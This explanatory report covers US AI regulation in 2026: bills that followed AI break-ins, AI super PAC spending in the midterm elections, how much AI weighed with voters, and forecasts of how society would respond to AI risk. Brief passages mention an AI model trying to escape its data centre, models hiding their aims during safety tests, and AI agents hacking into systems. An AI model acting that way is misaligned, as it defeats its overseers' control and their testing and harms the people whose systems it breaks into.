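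Both senators had a point, since a mandate that did not distinguish a frontier model from a pharmacy program would be a bad law, and a legislator who could not tell them apart might vote for it. But this is a drafting problem that legislators had already found workable ways to solve. California's law and the FRONTIER Act use a computing threshold that no prescription software comes near. Paul could have offered an amendment to narrow the bill, though a request for unanimous consent leaves little room for bargaining.

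The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a better test of whether legislators can handle a hard technical definition. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, announced the bill on 3 September. It would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, after which developers would need federal approval to deploy their most advanced systems. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that current employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill and that it was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress.

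*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, at first defined superintelligence to include any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Read literally, this might have banned models already on sale. By the time they introduced the bill on 23 September, less than three weeks later, the definition required a system to exceed human performance "across most domains", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. This removed much of the ambiguity. The definition also covers systems capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, which remains difficult to apply because a regulator would need to recognise that capability before the system was finished. No scientist has a reliable test for this, so even better-informed legislators could not have written one into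 the bill. The proposed pause is partly a way of managing without such a test.

Legislators can rely on other people's expertise. Hawley's letter drew on an investigation by two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research. The bills before Congress would have brought in more help, including the Energy Department's testers and, under the Sanders bill, an advisory board of scientists. Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment until it stopped funding the office in 1995, and it could create a similar one.

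But experts can advise only on what they can see. Casar complained to OpenAI that the outside investigators had received six days of supervised access and could not rule out errors in their own analysis. Hawley said that OpenAI had redacted important details. More expert staff in Congress would not have solved either problem, but a legal right to the company's records might have. Virginia has found a modest way around the shortage of information. Its task force will ask companies for the confidential reports they have already given to regulators in New York and the EU, according to Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026). Experts who depend on the companies for access or work also risk being captured by them.

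Ignorance of AI is a weak explanation for the absence of a law in 2026. Obernolte, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, and Ted Lieu, who co-sponsored a separate kill-switch bill in the House, has a degree in computer science. Their bills stalled too. Johnson's main objections concerned China and the proper role of government, and a technical briefing might not have changed his mind about either. Lack of knowledge probably mattered more indirectly, by making it easier for members to treat the warnings as exaggerated and let industry propose the rules.

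### Two readings of the response

One reason for hope is how much changed in a few weeks. Members of both parties wrote bills, a Republican senator opened an inquiry into a leading American company, and a bipartisan group of ten House members asked their leaders to fast-track AI oversight, as ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports. In November, more than two dozen House members joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate incidents and advise Congress on them. The break-ins had not killed anyone, and if Congress had rushed a law through in September, it might have been a poor one. The Patriot Act, for example, is remembered for the surveillance powers it granted as well as for how quickly it passed.

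On the hopeful reading, an adequate response to a first warning would be to establish what happened, with subpoenas if necessary, and then pass a binding law in the next session. The law would at least require companies to report incidents and submit to independent testing, and would let the government stop a model in an emergency. Trahan's reworked FRONTIER Act would do much of this. It would expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build their successors. The original version already allowed the commerce secretary to suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The hopeful reading would become hard to defend if the new Congress also passed no law in 2027.

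The sceptical reading gives more weight to companies' remaining freedom to decide whether to pause and what to disclose. They disclosed more incidents after signing the accord, though the conduct may have begun before they signed. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Congress did little after a bipartisan Senate group recommended at least $32 billion for AI development and safeguards in 2024. It also reports that a bill on children's safety online has stalled repeatedly, despite support from both parties. Attention after the break-ins could also fade, as concern about levees did in New Orleans.

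The most demanding sceptics thought only a halt would have been adequate. In late November Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, said that action "can't wait until 2027" and called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams. Geoffrey Hinton had recently warned that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, wanted companies to stop training frontier models immediately while the United States negotiated a deal with China for an international halt. Even the FRONTIER Act would not meet that standard, because it would let development continue until an official found that a catastrophic risk was imminent.

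In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill with that kind of threshold. According to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department could have asked a court to block a model only if a disaster was both foreseeable and imminent, and only if it was on the scale that SB 53 uses, with over 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. Nothing the companies have disclosed suggests that the July break-in came close to this, so the draft would probably not have let the government intervene. Safety advocates called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic said it would reconsider the thresholds.

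The two readings differ mainly over how many more warnings there will be. If AI incidents become more harmful by degrees, legislators will have more chances to act, and a Congress that spent 2026 learning and drafting would be better prepared for the next incident. Amartya Sen's account of famine would then offer some encouragement, since elected governments tend to act when there are visible victims and still time to help. But the break-ins of 2026 produced few visible victims. If the next serious incident is the catastrophe itself, the bills and hearings of 2026 will have helped very little unless a binding law was passed first.

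## AI in the American midterm elections of 2026

On 3 November 2026, less than four months after the first AI break-in, Americans elected the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. The Democrats won both chambers. Supporters and opponents of AI regulation spent more than $100 million between them on the campaign, mostly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with a candidate. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) described the result as a repudiation of Silicon Valley's biggest donors. Yet most candidates backed by the industry's main group won, so both sides could claim success.

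### Two groups with opposite aims

Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light federal regulation that overrides state laws. Public First started a few months later to oppose it and wants stricter safeguards. Both groups support Democrats and Republicans. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. Amodei gave Public First $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections.

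The figures in the table come from a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners at first count | 41 | 10 |
| Win rate | 85% | 59% |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided when Bloomberg counted. The group's candidate in one of them, the Mississippi Senate race, was Cindy Hyde-Smith, who eventually lost, according to CBS News' *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi 2026 Senate race, flipping seat in upset* (2026). The group's candidates therefore won at most 42 races.

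Counts of the spending differ. Stan cites a tracker run by the writer Molly White, which shows that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. The groups' own totals are probably higher partly because they include other contests, such as the Florida governor's race.

### Why win rates mislead

A win rate shows how often a group's candidates won, but not how many of them won because of the group. Suppose a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance. It can expect about 43 of the 48 to win, a win rate of 90%, even if its money changes nothing.

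Leading the Future has a similar record. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to Stan. In late October Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's riskier choices mostly lost. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier.

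Counting seats also ignores how much was spent on each one. On election night, White's *Election results* assessed what AI and cryptocurrency super PACs had spent on primaries for 88 seats. The super PACs got the result they wanted in 80 seats (91%), but only 72% of their money had gone to the winning side, so they tended to spend more per seat where they lost.

Graham's defeat is weak evidence that voters punished her for taking AI money, though it shows that the money was not enough for her to win. Most Republicans backed by either AI group lost, which suggests that a swing against their party mattered more than their views on AI. CBS News (2026) called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump", and its exit polls found widespread discontent over the cost of living, tariffs and military action against Iran.

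Backing a likely winner can still be worth the money if it brings access to someone who will vote on AI for years, but that person may not agree with the donors. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and supported state AI regulations that the group's donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

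### The primary Alex Bores lost

Both groups concentrated on primaries, where fewer people vote and many candidates are little known. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future thought it could do more in primaries to build name recognition and shape candidates' views on AI. The Democratic primary in New York's 12th District on 23 June was by far the most expensive of these contests.

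Alex Bores, a computer scientist and member of the New York State Assembly, was the lead sponsor of the state's RAISE Act. He promised mandatory incident reporting, independent testing of frontier models and contingency plans that might include a kill switch. In April he also proposed taxing AI use and shares in frontier companies to pay people who had lost their jobs to AI. His main opponent, Micah Lasher, had worked for the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and for Governor Kathy Hochul, who both endorsed him. The district is safely Democratic, so the primary winner would almost certainly go to Congress.

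Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025. Its advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data analysis company, and for taking donations from the company's employees. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* compares these attacks to the cryptocurrency industry's campaign against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. The super PAC Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Brown, who lost, and other politicians learned that opposing the industry could hurt them politically. Leading the Future meant to make a similar example of Bores.

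The attack harmed Bores but also brought him money and publicity. Groups that favour AI safety spent more than $19 million supporting him, including over $13 million from Public First's network. The rest included $3.3 million from a group funded by the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen and $2.5 million from one backed by AI workers and others close to the AI safety movement. Bloomberg's higher figure of $15 million for Public First may include later filings.

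Lasher won with about 39% of the vote. Bores got 34% or 35%, depending on how much of the count is included. Jack Schlossberg came third with 10.8%, according to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”*.

Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores, and his supporters spent more than twice as much. But Lasher also had at least $10 million in backing from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, so the outside money against Bores or for Lasher came to about $18 million, nearly as much as the AI safety groups spent. Bores also started well behind. He trailed by nine points in an independent poll in April, but by four points or less in polls in May, and some showed him ahead. On the prediction market Kalshi, where people bet on outcomes, his chances rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% on the day before the vote. This evidence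 does not show what would have happened without the spending, so Bores's loss does not prove that Leading the Future's money beat him or that money does not matter, but the attack clearly did not destroy his campaign.

Lasher, the winner, also supported regulation. He backed a national moratorium on building data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, and limits on the government's use of AI for mass surveillance. In his victory speech he said he would not take his cues from either of the AI companies involved. Voters who cared about AI could therefore back either man, so the result is a poor test of whether promising to regulate AI wins votes.

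The victory hurt Leading the Future. OpenAI employees objected strongly to its role, and Brockman cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million. Brown, the senator whose earlier defeat had served as the model, won an Ohio Senate seat in November after campaigning on unease about data centres.

### How much AI mattered to voters

Polls taken around the election seem to conflict. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. But almost no one named AI as the most important issue.

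| Poll | What it asked | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | How much of a factor AI and data centres were | 56% said crucial or major |
| *New York Times*/Siena, October | The most important issue | Under 1% |
| Gallup | How 11 issues ranked | 10th, ahead of climate change |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove the vote | 1%, the lowest of any option |

Cato Institute (2026) reports the *Times*/Siena and Gallup results. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports results from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm.

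These results are compatible because the questions were different. People can rate every issue as important, but a ranking question makes them choose. If every voter rated the cost of living 9 out of 10 for importance, health care 8 and AI 7, all of them might call AI a major factor, but none would name it as the most important. The 56% is also less impressive than it sounds. According to Cato, AI came last in several of NBC's exit polls, behind issues such as corruption and the cost of living.

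What these polls are trying to measure is salience, which is how much an issue weighs in a citizen's vote, as distinct from what the citizen thinks about it. A simple model of voting shows the difference. A voter gives each candidate a score by adding up the issues on which they agree, with each issue multiplied by its weight:

score = (weight of issue 1 × agreement on issue 1) + (weight of issue 2 × agreement on issue 2) + …

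Suppose a voter scores each candidate by how much the candidate agrees with the voter on each issue, weighted by the issue's salience, or how much it matters to the voter. If the economy has a weight of 9 and AI a weight of 1, a candidate who agrees with the voter only about the economy beats one who agrees only about AI, even if the voter wants strict AI laws. AI would decide the vote only if the candidates were almost equal on everything else.

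An issue that few people put first can still matter in a close race. If 1% of voters chose a candidate based on AI alone and split four to one, they would add 0.6 percentage points to one candidate's margin. The day after the election, with about 96% of the vote counted, only a few dozen votes separated the candidates in Mississippi. But Scott Colom, who won, had campaigned on health care and the cost of living.

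The ranking questions may understate AI's influence, because people who named the economy could have been thinking of jobs lost to AI. The 56% figure probably overstates it, because voters can call an issue a major factor after choosing a candidate for other reasons. That question also combined AI with data centres, so people afraid of extinction and people angry about their electricity bills could have given the same answer.

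### What people voted on when they voted on data centres

On the same day, opponents of data centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. The result was much clearer than any in the congressional races, but it is compatible with AI's low salience, because people who vote in a referendum decide a single question and don't have to weigh it against inflation or their view of Trump.

The measures varied widely. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) mentions a 180-day moratorium in Maine and a Kansas ban on building one type of battery storage. Cato notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that some only required approval for new sites or changed zoning rules. Campaigners tend to put questions on the ballot where they expect to win, so the 40 victories do not represent the whole country.

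Wider surveys nevertheless point the same way. PBS's *how data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reports that opposition rose from 49% in a poll early in the year to 61% that summer. In an August survey of 1,000 adults described by Talking Points Memo, 65% opposed building data centres in their communities, including 52% of Republicans. The researchers asked people to explain their opposition in their own words:

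| Reason for opposing data centres | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Damage to the environment, including water supplies | 28% |
| Harm to quality of life, such as noise | 15% |
| Broad distrust of AI or the industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

Most of the stated reasons would apply equally to a factory that used as much water and power. The 13% comes closest to concern about catastrophe, but it covers many kinds of distrust. One person in that group wanted AI "proven safe" before companies deployed it widely, which is close to what safety campaigners want. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told a webinar that voters were less angry about any one thing AI was doing than about feeling that the world was moving out of their control. The local votes are therefore good evidence that people dislike having the AI industry nearby, but weak evidence that they fear AI will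 kill them.

The measures could unintentionally affect catastrophic risk, since frontier models need data centres. The effect would be small if companies built elsewhere. Cato points to Google's $15 billion expansion in Malaysia and warns that American communities will lose the economic benefits. A ban that moves a data centre abroad may leave the danger unchanged and make the site harder for American officials to inspect.

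### What people say about slowing AI down

Most Americans want restraint when pollsters ask directly about the most dangerous forms of AI. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in spring 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a research group on technology and national security. Eighty per cent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. Support for the rules was high among both Republicans and Democrats.

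The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults that autumn. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The 64% includes both people who want a permanent ban and people who would accept superintelligence after enough testing, and they might disagree about an actual bill. Respondents may also never have thought about superintelligence before the survey, so a campaign against a ban could change their minds.

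The 2026 Associated Press and NORC poll described earlier also found that most Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Opinion has favoured caution both before and after the break-ins. But none of these surveys measured whether people would give up anything in particular for it, such as a cheaper product or a lead over China, or whether they would vote against a politician who ignored their views.

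### Whose preferences become law

A majority in a poll may matter little if policy follows other people's wishes. Martin Gilens, who later worked on the disaster surveys, and Benjamin Page tested this possibility in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes to federal policy, asked between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. For each proposal they estimated support among people with median incomes and among people at the 90th percentile of income, or about $146,000 per household in 2012. They also scored the positions of 43 powerful interest groups, by comparing how many supported the proposal with how many opposed it. Their model was, in simplified form:

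policy change = constant + *a* × median support + *b* × affluent support + *c* × interest-group support

The estimates were 0.76 for affluent support (*b*) and 0.56 for interest groups (*c*). The estimate for people with median incomes (*a*) was 0.03, too close to zero to show any influence. The government adopted about 18% of the changes that one in five affluent people supported, and about 45% of those that four in five supported.

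Critics replied that affluent and middle-income Americans usually want the same things. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) used the same data and found that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. This makes it hard to argue that only the rich count in the United States. Gilens answers that when the middle class gets what it wants because richer people also want it, that is coincidence rather than influence, and it could end whenever their interests diverge.

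Gilens and Page's finding suggests that companies' positions are a better guide to AI policy than polls are. The industry is divided, as the two super PAC networks show, and in Gilens and Page's model, opposing groups partly cancel each other out. Rules that some frontier companies accept, such as disclosure and outside audits, would therefore have a better chance of passing than a pause that nearly all of them oppose. California's move from SB 1047 to SB 53 fits this prediction. The industry should also have the most influence while AI matters little to voters, because politicians then risk few votes by siding with a donor.

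Supporters of regulation can take more hope from the critics' evidence. If affluent Americans are as worried about AI as everyone else, a law with broad public support should eventually pass even if parts of the industry object. But Gilens and Page would predict much the same in that case, so no one could tell from the passage of a modest law which side was right. A better test would be a proposal that the middle class supports but both the affluent and the companies oppose.

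Neither view implies that a law will come quickly. In Gilens and Page's data, even policy changes that 80% of the public supported happened only about 43% of the time. The failure to regulate AI despite similar majorities is therefore fairly ordinary for American politics.

### The new Congress

From January the Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Several members elected in November have made AI safety part of their careers. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI bills, and Manny Rutinel, who helped create Colorado's AI law, won House seats with help from Public First.

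The law firm Crowell & Moring lists many planned bills. Wiener wants independently verified safety standards, with fines for companies that violate them. Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead a process for testing models. Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy propose letting people sue the developers and operators of AI agents that hack into systems. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, would ban recursive self-improvement and superintelligence, going further than the Sanders and Casar bill he built on.

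Democrats have not decided who would handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become Speaker of the House, had left open the possibility of a special AI committee. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own powers. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who wanted a joint committee on AI, lost the contest for party leader to Chuck Schumer, whose position is unclear.

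The presidency is the larger obstacle. With 56 senators, the Democrats need four Republicans to end debate on an ordinary bill. If every member voted, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to override a veto. They could attach AI rules to a bill that Trump would be reluctant to veto, such as the annual defence bill, but he vetoed that bill in 2020 and Congress had to override him.

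Bills about the local effects of AI may advance more easily than bills about catastrophic risk. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bipartisan energy bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from some of the costs of data centres. People could see those costs on their monthly electricity bills, and members of both parties had heard complaints about them during the campaign. There are also bipartisan bills on catastrophic risk, but none has yet received a comparable vote.

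State governments may act sooner. The Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states. Cato expects the deadlock in Washington to push more AI legislation to the states.

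## How expectations of public response change policy positions

Most Americans told pollsters in 2025 and 2026 that they wanted restraint on AI, but hardly any put the issue first when they voted. People who want to reduce catastrophic risk therefore have to guess how the public and governments will react as the danger grows. A campaign for strict regulation may be wasted effort if such regulation is coming anyway, but it may be the most useful thing anyone can do if governments would otherwise fail to act until it is too late. In a 2023 essay, *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued for the more hopeful guess, that strict regulation is coming anyway. He was writing for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited money and time, and many of whom work on AI safety.

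### The expectation that nobody will react

Barnett objected to "the assumption of an inattentive humanity" in many stories about AI catastrophe, in which governments and the public either miss the danger or do little about it. One of his examples was a scenario by the researcher Marius Hobbhahn, in which someone uses AI to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, another AI model tries to escape its data centre, and the public forgets both as quickly as an oil spill. Stefan Schubert, who studies how people reason about such risks, found this implausible. He replied that people understand oil spills and do not expect each one to lead to something worse, but that harm from a poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year would frighten them much more.

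The pessimistic view remains common. Female Invest's *It's clear we won't regulate AI for safety's sake*, a repost of a *Financial Times* column, argues that societies are slow to notice a technology's downsides and even slower to attempt cautious regulation. Its example is carbon dioxide emissions, whose history it begins with the American scientist Eunice Newton Foote in 1856.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that AI could kill everyone, offered a more specific reason for pessimism. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) is about AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, known as AGI. It begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded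 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough.

According to Yudkowsky, each student glanced at the others, saw calm faces and did not want to look foolish. A fire alarm solves this problem by creating common knowledge, which means that everyone knows there may be a fire and knows that everyone else knows. An alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door, since most alarms are false, but it lets people leave without embarrassment.

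He predicted that AI would produce many warning signs but no clear alarm, because people could dispute every sign. Even the inventors of a technology often misjudge how close it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. Sceptics can also explain away each new achievement in AI. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned mainly that a computer could play chess without much general intelligence. The sceptics will often be right, because the impressive tasks that machines master first tend to be easier than people had thought.

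AI researchers had said they would be convinced that AGI was near if, for example, they could see how to build it with the tools they had. Yudkowsky argued that they would see this only when AGI was nearly finished. He was mainly answering researchers who wanted to wait for a clearer sign before working on safety, but his argument also applies to legislators, who may each be privately worried and still wait for colleagues to act.

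### Why Barnett expected regulation

Barnett thought the events of 2023 had already contradicted the pessimists. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain had organised an international summit, Congress had held hearings, and leading scientists had signed a public statement about extinction. This happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had tiny economic effects. The timing suggested to him that impressive new language models, rather than a special push by effective altruists, had prompted the response.

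Barnett expected the pattern to continue because people often think ahead, listen to experts, and naturally care about not being killed by AI. He also expected AI to improve noticeably over several years, which would give regulators time to study failures. In a 2011 debate, Yudkowsky had described a small team building a superhuman AI in a basement before anyone noticed. By 2023 Barnett considered that scenario very unlikely, and if he was right, a major reason for expecting governments to be unprepared no longer held.

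To make his view testable, Barnett chose a problem that pessimists thought regulators would miss. An AI model might behave well during tests while hiding other aims, and an official might accept a superficial test. Barnett gave a 60–90% probability that the United States would adopt safety rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. For example, developers might have to test a model in a realistic simulation, alter its internal settings and question it again, or use a second model as a lie detector.

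Barnett reasoned that if regulation was coming anyway, advocates should work on making it "thoughtful and well-targeted" rather than on making sure it happened. He worried more about hasty rules than about public indifference, and gave the example of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998 with strong support from both parties. The law made it illegal to bypass copy protection, even for people who infringed no copyright, and some critics think it discouraged research in cryptography. He therefore preferred expert-guided policymaking and carefully qualified messages to mass public advocacy.

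Readers of Barnett's essay replied that the policies of 2023 had not "just happened", because people worried about AI risk had worked hard for them. Another reader disagreed in part, arguing that China had regulated recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and the EU had drafted its AI Act, without much influence from people who feared extinction. But this reader also thought such people had shaped key parts of Biden's order, which would otherwise have looked more like the administration's earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. If so, governments may regulate AI by default but leave out catastrophic risk, which Barnett's argument requires them to regulate by default too.

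One reply identified an underlying disagreement about what it would take to make AI safe. People who think ordinary testing can do it will see the policies of 2023 as a good start, while those who think only a halt would be enough will see them as nearly irrelevant. Barnett acknowledged that his objections to a pause were often based on how hard he thought AI would be to control, rather than on how he expected society to respond.

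### Sleepwalk bias and self-defeating forecasts

Schubert (2016) gave a general argument for optimism in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*. The paper uses the term "sleepwalk bias" for forecasting as if people will not react to a danger they can see. Karl Marx, for instance, assumed that ruling classes would do nothing to avert a revolution. Many people expected computers to fail at the start of 2000, but programmers corrected much of the faulty code beforehand.

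Schubert thought one cause of the bias was that extending an existing trend is easier than working out how people will try to change it. People also confuse predictions with warnings. Someone who says "there will be a disaster" is literally making a prediction, but may mean it as a warning that there will be a disaster unless we act.

Schubert thought only that forecasters overestimate how often societies sleepwalk into disaster, and that this was one reason among others to worry somewhat less. Testing this claim would require a representative sample of past warnings. Readers of his post objected that climate change, depleted fisheries and the Second World War would belong in that sample too. No sample could include a disaster that ended civilisation, because nobody would have survived to compile it.

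A warning can also prevent the thing it predicts. Suppose, for illustration, that the true risk of a disaster depends on the risk *f* that a trusted forecaster publishes:

actual risk = 0.5 − 0.4 × *f*

If a forecaster publishes a risk of 50%, people take precautions and the risk falls to 30%. If the forecaster publishes 10%, people relax and the risk is 46%. Only a forecast of about 36% would be accurate. In some cases no accurate forecast exists. If people act only when the published risk exceeds 30%, and their action cuts the risk from 50% to 10%, then any forecast up to 30% is too low and any higher forecast is too high. For this reason, *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional forecasts, such as "The risk is 50% if nobody acts and 10% if people do," which stay true however people respond.

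Optimistic forecasts can defeat themselves too, as Schubert recognised. If advocates hear that strong regulation is nearly certain and stop campaigning, they may make it less likely. One reader raised a related problem: Barnett's 60–90% forecast assumed that advocates would be at work, so it didn't estimate what would happen without them. Barnett answered that a forecast without advocates had little value, since people worried about AI risk would almost certainly intervene. But he was advising those same people to do less public advocacy, and whether that is good advice depends on how much difference such advocacy makes. If the chance of good rules were 80% with a public campaign and 40% without one, the 80% would be a poor reason to cancel the campaign. Barnett did warn against complacency, and he wanted to redirect effort rather than end it.

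### When a campaign is worth more than better drafting

A simple model shows how much depends on the forecast. Its numbers are invented, and quality runs from 0 for a useless rule to 1 for an ideal one:

value = probability of a rule × quality of the rule

Without further work, the probability is *p* and the quality is 0.5. A mass campaign halves the chance that there will be no rule, but it produces a cruder one, with a quality of 0.4. Expert work on the drafting leaves the probability unchanged and raises quality to 0.7. The two options are then worth:

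campaign = (1 − (1 − *p*)/2) × 0.4 = 0.2 + 0.2*p*

expert work = 0.7*p*

| Starting probability | No further work | Mass campaign | Expert work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.56 |

The campaign and the expert work do equally well if the rule has a 0.4 probability of passing without a campaign. Barnett's entire range is above 0.4, so his advice follows from his forecast. At 0.8, a campaign is worse than doing nothing, because it lowers the quality of a rule that would probably have passed anyway. This is true whenever the probability is above about 0.67. But an advocate who puts the probability at 0.1 has an equally good reason to campaign, because better drafting helps only if the rule passes.

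The result depends on the assumption that campaigns make rules worse. If a campaign left quality at 0.5, it would do better than expert work at any probability below about 0.56. Advocates could also do both, though this would cost more. If the two effects on quality were additive, giving a quality of 0.6, the combination would do better than expert work alone at any probability below 0.75.

A rule's quality and its chance of being adopted are also harder to separate in practice. Experts who make a bill stricter may make it less likely to pass, as California's experience with SB 1047 and SB 53 suggests. The model also gives the same value to a rule adopted in 2034 as to one adopted in 2027, which is a serious omission if the danger is growing quickly.

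It also treats having no new rule as worth zero, which matters for the weak federal preemption that AI Now Institute's *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* warns against. Suppose that existing state laws are worth 0.3 and a federal law that replaces them is worth 0.2. Passing the federal law would then do harm, and a campaign that made it more likely to pass would increase the expected harm.

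### How the forecasts have fared

The executive order that Barnett cited as a clear sign of society's diligence lasted less than 15 months. Signed by Biden in October 2023, it required developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* predicted that he would probably restore some of it. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, Trump's later Executive Order 14409 includes measures against national security risks but rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) links the turn against regulation to fear of losing technological leadership to China.

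Barnett expected rules to become stricter and broader as AI became more capable. One of his readers warned in 2023 that this trend might reverse, and American federal policy later became looser during a period of rapid AI progress. Barnett had relied heavily on an executive order that the next president could cancel.

| Expectation | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Barnett: AI will frighten the public before it causes a catastrophe | Largely borne out |
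| Barnett: rules will become stricter as AI becomes more capable | Mixed: the EU and several states added rules, while Washington removed some |
| Barnett: American rules for uncovering deception before 2035 | Open |
| Yudkowsky in 2011: a small team builds superhuman AI almost unnoticed | Contradicted so far by a very large and visible industry |
| Yudkowsky in 2017: every sign of danger will remain open to argument | Largely borne out |

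The forecast about deception cannot be scored until 2035. California's SB 53 comes closest to satisfying it, because it requires developers to report some cases in which a model deceives them, but it does not require them to run tests that would uncover the deception.

Forecasters disagreed about how likely such rules were even before the break-ins of 2026. Mantic's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* reproduces prices from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. In February 2026, traders there gave an 82% chance to what appears to be Barnett's question but only 23% to a federal AI safety statute or executive order that year. *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025), on the forecasting site Metaculus, listed a 25% chance that the federal government would mandate safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029.

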